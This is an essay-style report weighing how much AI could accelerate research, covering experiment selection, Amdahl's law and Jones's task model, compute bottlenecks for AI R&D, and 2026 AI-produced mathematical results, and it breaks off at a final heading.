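Even rational scientists may stick to what they already know. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a group of people who choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. Everyone learns the value of any project that someone tries, and several people can benefit from the same project.

In an example with invented numbers, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 3, and a 10% chance of being worth 10. If nobody knows in advance what any project is worth, each person tries a different one in the first round, and all five move to the best one in the second. They have a 41% chance of finding a project worth 10, and each earns about 7.0 on average over the two rounds.

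Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 3. Someone who chooses it twice earns 6, but someone who explores alone in the first round can expect only 5.3. So nobody explores, the group never finds a project worth 10, and everyone ends up worse off than they would have been without the extra information.

A planner in charge of all five people would avoid this problem by sending four of them to the unknown projects and leaving one with the safe choice. The average would rise to 7.3, which is better than with no information. The harm occurs because each person waits for somebody else to take the risk. As with grant applications, a single ideal reasoner would avoid the problem, but many separate AIs might not.

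In the team's online experiment, revealing a medium-value project lowered the group's earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. The team then examined genetic research on 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019. When researchers had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than when all the early candidates had been poor, and the average delay was 2.8 years.

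Some diseases may have no single gene with a strong effect, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had searched badly. The results held up when the team accounted for this by using the fact that researchers tend to study a gene earlier if mice have it too, whether or not it matters for a particular disease. Breakthroughs took 20.2 years on average, so avoiding a delay of 2.8 years would make them only about 1.2 times faster in calendar time.

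Large organisations can already do some of this planning. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how a group of large laboratories, which spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015, divided resources between safe projects and unfamiliar ones. The laboratories explored extensively, which raised their productivity considerably. An ideal planner would improve on their choices less than on those of a field of small laboratories that depend on one grant at a time.

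### Machines that choose experiments

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own experiments to work out which yeast genes do which jobs in making certain amino acids. It grew strains that each lacked one gene, gave them different nutrients, and used the results to rule out hypotheses. It chose each new experiment by weighing the price of the chemicals against how well the result would divide the remaining hypotheses.

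This method cost a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random and a third as much as always running the cheapest one. Choosing by price alone, with no reasoning about hypotheses, was therefore about 33 times cheaper than choosing at random. People performed about as well as the robot. The biologists already knew what the genes did, so the true answer was among the robot's hypotheses.

Active learning applies the same idea to statistical models. The program chooses the experiments it expects to improve its model most, and updates the model after each batch. In 2016 Armaghan Naik and colleagues used such a program to study how 48 chemicals change the location of 48 proteins inside cells. It ran 29% of the possible experiments and predicted the results of the whole set with about 92% accuracy. The saving is measured against running every experiment, which few biologists would do if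 they had any idea which ones were likely to be informative.

In 2021, Benjamin Shields and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which 50 expert chemists competed with a program to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction. The researchers already had results for all 1,728 combinations of conditions, so each player could request a result and see it immediately. The chemists' knowledge helped them make better first choices, but after about 15 experiments the program was ahead on average, and its results were more consistent.

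Self-driving laboratories combine programs of this kind with robots that do the experiments. A 2025 review by Adedire Adesiji and colleagues collected published measurements of these laboratories' acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments another method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the laboratory needs. The median was 6, and the factor tended to be larger with more variables to adjust. The other method was usually a simple one, such as random sampling. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a test in which their laboratory did badly.

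| How a machine chose experiments | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot scientist | Random choice | 100 times cheaper |
| Robot scientist | Cheapest experiment first | 3 times cheaper |
| Robot scientist | People | About the same |
| Active learning on chemicals and proteins | Running every experiment | 3.4 times fewer experiments |
| Self-driving laboratories (median) | Usually random or another simple method | 6 times fewer experiments |
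| Program for choosing reaction conditions | Expert chemists | Ahead after about 15 experiments |

The large factors all come from comparisons with methods that use little or no knowledge of the subject. The advantage over people who know the subject is much smaller or disappears. The tasks were also narrow, with the goal and the possible experiments already defined. The results show how quickly a machine can find a good recipe or fill in a table, but finding a new theory may be quite different.

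### Can random experiments lead to better theories?

Random choice is easy to beat in most of these studies, but it outperformed the other strategies in a simulation by the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova and colleagues. They published the results in February 2026 in the journal *Collective Intelligence*, as *Against theory-motivated experimentation*.

The simulated world is a space of possible observations with many dimensions, in which the observations form clusters. Artificial scientists collect observations from it and try to summarise them with fewer dimensions, and the summary is their theory. Each scientist is a small neural network that learns to compress its data and then reconstruct them. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) describes the ways of choosing the next observation, which Dubova and colleagues compared with random sampling:

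- confirmation, which looks for data that fit the current theory;
- falsification, which looks for data that the theory should get wrong;
- crucial experiments, which look where different scientists' theories disagree;
- novelty, which looks far from everything observed so far.

Dubova and colleagues scored each theory on the data its own scientist had collected, and then on a representative sample of the whole space. Choosing experiments at random produced the theories that scored best on the representative sample. Scientists guided by theory often scored well on their own data, because they had gathered a narrow set that was easy to explain. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute that these scientists developed "an illusion of progress". She also said it is too early for human scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

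An earlier test of the idea, *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023), had mixed results. It replaced the abstract world with four established models of human thinking, such as one of how people choose between gambles. A program had to recover each model from 50 rounds of ten simulated experiments. Choosing experiments at random usually worked at least as well as the alternatives, and strategies guided by the current model again sampled too narrow a range. But for the gambling model, looking for data that would falsify the current theory worked significantly better than choosing at random.

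Matiasz and colleagues found that careful choice beat random choice, but this need not conflict with these results. Their program had the true diagram on its list, so each well-chosen experiment brought it closer to the truth. Musslick and colleagues' program used a standard statistical formula that could reproduce the main effects of each model but not its exact form. Dubova's scientists had to represent a complicated world with a simpler summary. When every available theory is somewhat wrong, the experiment that looks most informative under those theories may not be. Random experiments at least continue to produce unexpected data.

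There is a little evidence that theories can mislead people in the same way. *The Valley of Bad Theory* describes an experiment in which people took turns adjusting a wheel to make it roll faster. In some groups, each person could pass on only their data to the next, while in others they could pass on their theories too. The groups that shared only data did better. People who inherited a theory about one of the two physical effects learned more about that effect and less about the other.

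But both simulations score a theory by its average accuracy over all possible experiments. This favours random choice, which spreads its data across the same range, but scientists often care most about rare conditions. An astronomer who measured the motions of randomly chosen objects would find that Newton's theory fits almost all of them, and would have little reason to look for a better theory.

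Choosing experiments at random also requires a list of possible experiments. Dubova and colleagues fixed that list beforehand, and their scientists could make any observation on it equally easily. In real research, somebody has to think of the quantity worth measuring and often has to build the instrument. *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists*, published in The Transmitter, warns neuroscientists against "random walk science" and argues that theory guides too few experiments. The eclipse expeditions of 1919 depended on such guidance. Without a theory that gravity bends starlight, few people would have thought to photograph the stars around the eclipsed Sun and compare their positions with those in photographs taken at night.

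## How far do experiments and institutions limit the speedup?

Even well-chosen experiments take time to run. Cells take days to divide, mice take months to age, and a scientist may wait a year for a grant before starting. If these steps continue to take as long as they do now, faster thinking will shorten only the thinking part of a project.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share p of a job's time goes on steps that become s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

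1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes one year of a three-year project. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 2.1 years, a speedup of about 1.4. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so the speedup can't exceed 1.5. The whole project could be ten times as fast only if thinking took at least nine-tenths of the time.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman uses the law to dispute AI companies' forecasts. New AI systems can review the literature and propose hypotheses in hours instead of weeks or months. But if those tasks take up 5% of a project's time, a figure he chose as an illustration, making them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. He thinks the real delays come from grants, which take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, from recruiting patients, which can take years,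 and from ethics approvals and data-sharing agreements, which take many months.

Institutions cause many of these delays and could change them. Blekhman suggests funding decisions within four weeks and publication within two weeks. In a hypothetical five-year project, scientists wait 15 months for funding, 6 for approvals and 6 for peer review. They spend 24 months on experiments and 9 on thinking and writing.

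| Change, added one at a time | Length in months | Calendar speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| Thinking and writing take no time | 51 | 1.2 |
| Funding and approvals take a month each, review takes half a month | 26.5 | 2.3 |
| Experiments take half as long | 14.5 | 4.1 |

Institutions that acted promptly would help this project far more than infinitely fast thinking would. The gain in output would be smaller than the gain in time, though, because scientists waiting for a grant usually work on something else.

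### Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers money as well as time. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among these tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

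Jones measures this dependence with a number θ. If r is the output of each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and slow tasks count for much more. As θ falls further, the overall speed depends increasingly on the slowest task alone.

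In American and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. The other third pays for computers, microscopes, buildings and materials. Jones asks how much faster progress could become if machines were infinitely productive at some research tasks. With θ at −1, the speedup is 1/u², where u is the share of today's spending that goes on the remaining tasks.

| What becomes infinitely productive | u | Greatest possible speedup |
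|---|---|---|
| All spending except labour | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Half of that spending (the part AI can do) | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All spending except labour, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All spending except labour, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

In the first row, a third of the work becomes instantaneous, as in Amdahl's example, but the speedup is 2.25 instead of 1.5 because the money saved is spent on the remaining work. Suppose a laboratory spends £3 million on a three-year project, including £1 million and one year on the machine tasks. Once those tasks take no time and cost nothing, the project takes two years. If the laboratory also spends the spare £1 million on the human tasks, they get 1.5 times as much money and the project takes 16 months, which is 2.25 times as fast as the original 36.

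This works only if extra staff can finish the remaining tasks sooner. If the slow task is a two-year trial, the laboratory can instead use the spare money to run more projects at once. Its effort speedup is still 2.25, but it gets each result only 1.5 times as fast.

The 225 in the last row is generous because it assumes that buildings, materials and telescopes, as well as computers, become infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending stayed only as productive as it is now, the ceiling would fall to 18. Finite improvements would also give a smaller factor. In Jones's example, where machines already do half of all tasks, making them ten times as productive and giving them 90% of the tasks humans do yields a factor of 14.

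The choice of θ matters just as much. With weaker dependence (θ = −½), the 225 would become 3,375, and with stronger dependence (θ = −2) it would become 58. Jones takes −1 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how research teams' results varied with their members. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. It appeared to be negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. These estimates concern how much a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, and the same value may not apply to computers and lab equipment such as centrifuges.

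Jones also makes a rougher argument. His computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't advance millions of times faster than it used to. Evidently, a huge speedup in one task has not sped up the rest of their work to match.

Other economists use formulas that put no ceiling on the speedup. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) multiply the productivity of four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Taken literally, this means that designing ten times as well produces ten times as much science, however slow the tests are. A harmonic mean of four equally important stages would give a factor of only 1.3 for the same improvement. Agrawal and his colleagues do expect slow experiments and clinical trials to limit overall progress. They also report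 a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which infinite automation of all mental work, about a third of the economy, raises total output by only 50%, the same factor of 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives.

### Fewer experiments and faster instruments

Amdahl's law and Jones's model both assume that a discovery requires the same experiments as before, but an ideal reasoner might need fewer. If its thinking took no time and it needed half as many experiments, it would finish the three-year project in one year, rather than the two it would need with all the experiments. This would be a speedup of 3. A tenfold speedup would require cutting the experiments by a factor of nearly seven. Machines that choose experiments have achieved reductions of about that size only in comparison with simple methods, not with experts.

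Those machines had little capacity for extra thinking. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a world where so much thinking is available that it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the most useful experiments. AI systems could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Amodei accepts much of this but expects a limit, because some things can't be deduced and scientists have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn them.

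Money could also make experiments faster. Yudkowsky argues that people have had little reason to build much faster instruments, since slow human brains would still have held up the work. Once instruments became the bottleneck, a sensible investor would pay to improve them. Jones's laboratory can move money to slow tasks, but it can't invent a better way of doing them. Yudkowsky also raises the objection that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program. Slow equipment could therefore hold back even a very capable AI for a while.

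Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that said it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance, and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the gain came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI. The example also suggests that some of the delays he lists are easier to remove than they look, at least for a company with money. Most of the work of developing a drug still remains after a quick first result in mice.

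### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky judges what limits a field by whether its instruments sit idle overnight. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their main instruments and would never switch them off so that staff could sleep. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he writes, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematics was at the other extreme in 2013, depending almost entirely on how fast people could think. Most laboratories shut overnight, so Yudkowsky infers that researchers rather than instruments limit most fields.

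If a laboratory is closed at night, its researchers are not queuing for the equipment. But they may have bought enough microscopes to avoid a queue because microscopes are cheap compared with salaries. Experiments may also continue while the building is empty, since cells grow and mice age overnight. A biologist who never slept would still have to wait for them.

The test also doesn't separate thinking from manual work. If a laboratory closes because nobody is there to move samples between machines, a faster thinker would still need a robot or a night shift to keep it running. Opening 168 hours a week instead of 50 could speed up such work by a factor of at most 3.4, and a well-funded laboratory could get part of that gain today by hiring more technicians. Yudkowsky's observation is therefore good evidence that many laboratories could produce more with their present equipment, but weak evidence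 that slow thinking limits their output.

### AlphaFold and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky made one prediction about bottlenecks that people can now check. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, and in 2013 nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain's sequence. Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody could solve this by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (the ability to build machines molecule by molecule) was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". He offered this as one step in a series of arguments and counterarguments about whether slow equipment would hold back a superintelligence.

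He was right that better algorithms could make great progress on the problem. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It has since produced more than 200 million predictions, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Demis Hassabis, one of the winners, compares this to doing a billion years of PhD work in one year. His comparison assumes five years of work per structure, but nobody would have paid for most of that work, so it is a poor measure of how much faster biology became.

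Six years later, nobody has built the kind of molecular machinery that Yudkowsky had in mind. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is only one of many steps. An engineer also has to design new molecules, work out how they move and fit together, make them, and test whether they work. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, since it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

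AlphaFold's history shows that solving protein structure was not enough to bring nanotechnology soon afterwards. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view of what a superintelligence could achieve, because AlphaFold does only one of the steps and a superintelligence might be able to do the others too.

Jones cites AlphaFold as a huge gain at one important task that did little to speed up drug design overall. He gives no data, but the claim fits his model, in which progress would be only 11% faster if finding structures took 5% of the spending on a new drug and then became free. Amodei sees AlphaFold as a proof of principle because it beat decades of careful physical modelling. Both can be right, because Amodei expects AI to take over the other tasks too.

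### The forecasts

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. Many projects can run at the same time, but each needs several rounds of experiments. He expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, so 5 to 10 years leaves time for five to ten successive rounds.

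In Jones's model with θ at −1, a tenfold speedup requires machines to take over about half of the tasks that people now do. With exactly half, even infinitely productive machines would give only a ninefold speedup. With 80%, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today to reach tenfold. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or people, and invents new methods. His forecast would be possible in Jones's model if such a system could do most research tasks, but not if it directed people who still did most of the work by hand.

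MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not drive a century of technological progress in a decade, across all fields together. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600- to 1,000-fold over the decade, because research gets harder as it advances. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even their conservative projection has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches human effort, which is 1,000 times the raised requirement.

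The extra factor of ten is the weak point because it depends on the assumption that more thinking can always overcome a shortage of experiments. In Jones's model, once the remaining tasks set a ceiling of 4, ten-million-fold growth has no more effect than million-fold growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that the ceiling would rise as AIs found better experiments and robots did more of the work, but their calculation doesn't show how quickly.

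They also argue that slow fields don't prevent a large average speedup. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply a century's worth of progress. Jones thinks the economy works differently, because people need progress in many areas at once. Suppose half of all fields advance a hundred times as fast and the other half don't change. The ordinary average speedup is about 50-fold, but the harmonic mean is only about 2-fold. The ordinary average may be a fair measure of how many discoveries people make, and the harmonic mean of how much their lives improve.

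Agrawal and his colleagues contrast the company leaders with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks it unlikely that AI will transform science within ten years. They think it is too early to tell who is right, but note that optimistic forecasts help company leaders raise money. Despite his 5% example, Blekhman expects substantial gains eventually, once institutions have changed. Companies likewise took more than a decade to reorganise their work around computers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could itself remove some of the delays, for example by searching health records for patients who could join a trial.

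### Does computing power limit AI research?

Experiments could limit the speedup even in AI research, where they run on computers but need a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If automated researchers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

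The speedup depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this using the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies buy more computing per employee. An increase of more than 1% means that computing and employees are good substitutes, while a smaller increase means that each is of limited use without the other.

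The first model gives an increase of 2.58%, so researchers and computing power would be good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, and it gives −0.10%. The economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The results differ because a unit of computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment as large as the latest AI model has become more expensive.

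The data are too poor to settle the matter. They consist of only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that companies always used a third as much computing for research as for training, but the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI implies that it used nine times as much for research as for training. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the real ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

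Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the objection is a powerful one. He uses the same kind of formula as Jones, with equal weight on thinking and computing, and calculates how fast AI software could improve if thinking became unlimited and computing power stayed fixed:

| Dependence (Jones's θ) | Greatest possible speedup |
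|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Davidson thinks the value for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. The economists' estimates come from settings such as factories, where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by perhaps a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models and stop bad experiments early, and each improvement in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson adds that if they needed experiments close to the size of the largest models, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of computing power.

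Part of his case is circular, since he rejects the lower values of θ because the ceilings they imply seem too low to him. A commenter on the essay makes a better objection, which is that the formula measures the ceiling from today's pace and assumes that companies now have about the right balance of people and chips. For a company with a single slow researcher, the same formula would have implied that billions of superintelligences could make it only a few times faster, but real AI companies are already much faster than that.

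Choosing better experiments should matter as much in AI research as in biology, and the benefit is easier to measure. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, and expresses their skill as a multiple of computing power, so a researcher with twice the skill reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether software alone could produce such an explosion. According to the limited data, it could not if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some innovations help only at large scale, which would make it hard to improve software quickly without more computing power.

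Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. By their rough calculation, this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Both the 15% and 9% figures are very uncertain. Below the 15% threshold, AI can still make research considerably faster, but continued acceleration would require more people or computing power.

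### The Covid-19 vaccines

The thinking behind one covid-19 vaccine took almost no time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had designed a vaccine. It used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein. American regulators authorised it on 18 December.

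| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

A designer who needed no time would have brought the vaccine forward from day 342 to day 340. Better reasoning might have saved far more time before 2020, because the quick design depended on years of work on mRNA and related viruses. Amodei mentions that scientists were slow to support the inventor of mRNA vaccines.

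He also says that the time from the first injection to authorisation, which was nine months, should arguably have been about two. The vaccine would then have arrived in about 126 days, 2.7 times as fast. But volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The large trial also had to continue until enough of its 30,000 volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo. A two-month schedule would have meant accepting much weaker evidence or deliberately infecting volunteers.

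The trials provided information that nobody had in January. Moderna's vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. The German company CureVac made an mRNA vaccine with instructions for essentially the same viral protein. CureVac's vaccine prevented only 48% of cases in its large trial, which reported in 2021. The company blamed new variants of the virus, while other scientists blamed its use of unmodified RNA, which limited the dose that people could tolerate.

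## What has happened where AI now does much of the reasoning?

If slow or poor thinking mainly holds research back, AI should by now have changed mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the most and drug testing the least. The results of 2026 fit that pattern. They show more clearly how much sooner discoveries arrive than why they arrive sooner.

### Six months of solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and took the hundred most discussed. Thirty-two of them got an answer in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people working closely with them. Mathematicians had settled fewer than that in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year.

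Thirty-two problems solved in six months is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the record year and at least 70 times the earlier average. No other calendar speedup in research this large and well documented comes to mind. That rate can't continue on this list, which would run out of open problems within about a year, and the easiest were presumably solved first. AI companies have a reason to aim at famous problems, so the count may overstate the speedup in mathematics as a whole.

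*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them on a single day in October. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It supplied complete proofs for 42% in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

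About 91% of the attempts therefore produced nothing worth publishing, much the same failure rate as for drugs that enter human trials. But failure costs very little here. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the 4,000 attempts cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. (That leaves out the cost of training the model, and at least one of the most important results took far more than three hours.)

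Few announcements allow even this rough calculation. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They chose 68 hard problems associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by somebody, many of them in OpenAI's October release. A stronger model and a larger budget could each explain the difference, and nobody has published a comparison that separates them.

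### Two short answers

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. Each map has a determinant, which measures how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that near neighbours never land on the same spot. The conjecture held that the map must then be reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. With u = 1 + xy, it is

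F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this in a few minutes with basic arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the whole result by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Levent Alpöge, who announced the result, credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

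Blind search would almost certainly have missed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, and there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao makes this point in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, and then explains why the example works. A cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic is therefore three-to-one, which is why the counterexample can send three points to the same place. If the two polynomials have no root in common, a small change can't mix up their factors, so the multiplication is still locally reversible. Finally, one slice of the space of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao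 can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

The second short answer, to the invariant subspace problem, came on 2 December. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation sends at least one line into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Much of quantum mechanics is set in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, and the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space also sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. An internal Claude model built an operator that has no such subspace.

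Antipov (2026) is headlined *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), referring to the five-page proof of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which passed three proof checkers. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a wider class, so they had good reason to look for one here.

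Both results support the argument that people can overlook answers for decades when they already have everything they need to find them. Neither result used a new observation or an expensive instrument, and the Jacobian example relies largely on school algebra. But an answer can be short and still hard to find, just as an encryption key can be short and still hard to guess.

Other results are beyond human reach in their present form. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, in a 199-page paper. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, produced the full proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it is more than 250,000 pages long. At five minutes a page, one person would need about twelve working years to read it.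 No mathematician could attempt work on that scale, though a shorter proof may exist, since people often find shorter proofs after learning that a theorem is true.

### Speed, numbers or better thinking?

Shortly before the flood of results, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that language models have two clear advantages. They know a great deal of mathematics, and they are fast enough to keep trying after many failed attempts. He noticed that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable person with a small hint could have found it quite easily.

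In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes how OpenAI's model solved two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model used his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and two papers based on it. Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome across the same kind of gap, but here a machine both noticed the connection and proved that it worked.

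The small hint may matter more than the experts suggest. As in Yudkowsky's argument about Einstein, most of the work may be finding the right candidate, and a hint can spare researchers years of trying the others.

Speed alone can greatly increase the chance of solving a problem. Suppose that each idea for a proof has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. A mathematician who tries 20 ideas in a year has a 2% chance of solving the problem. A machine that tries 2,000 equally poor ideas has an 86% chance. A mathematician whose ideas are ten times as likely to work has only an 18% chance after 20 attempts. We therefore can't tell from a list of solved problems whether a model has better ideas or just tries more of them.

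OpenAI says that almost all the October results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues add that the three-hour limit rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind earlier results. So large teams were not necessary, and the coordination losses that hamper teams of agents did not arise. But one agent can try many ideas in three hours, and OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the proofs.

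Gowers found that the models he used lacked a "nose", an experienced researcher's sense of which lines are worth following. They suggested approaches that looked promising until he thought about them. When they failed to answer a question, they would offer a supposed reduction to a narrower one, and this could happen five times in a row with no visible progress. One possible cause is that published proofs leave out failed attempts, so models have little data from which to learn which directions are likely to work. Gowers suggests penalising dead ends during training, and thinks models may well acquire a nose within a year or two.

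He also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce a great many results. Those results came two months later, which should raise anyone's estimate of the models, including his, though a 91% failure rate is also what one would expect from fast workers with only ordinary skill at choosing what to try. His observation that the most famous AI results in August were nearly all examples or counterexamples no longer describes AI's results well. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

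All these systems are a long way from an ideal reasoner. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so an ideal reasoner would already know every theorem that has a proof. OpenAI's model failed on nine-tenths of the problems it tried. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from August in which Claude at first doubted its own correct finding, possibly because it had learned from its training data that open problems are hard. It reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. If a reasoner this imperfect can settle in hours what people had left open for decades, people must be even further from the ideal, at least in proving theorems.

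### What mathematics still needs

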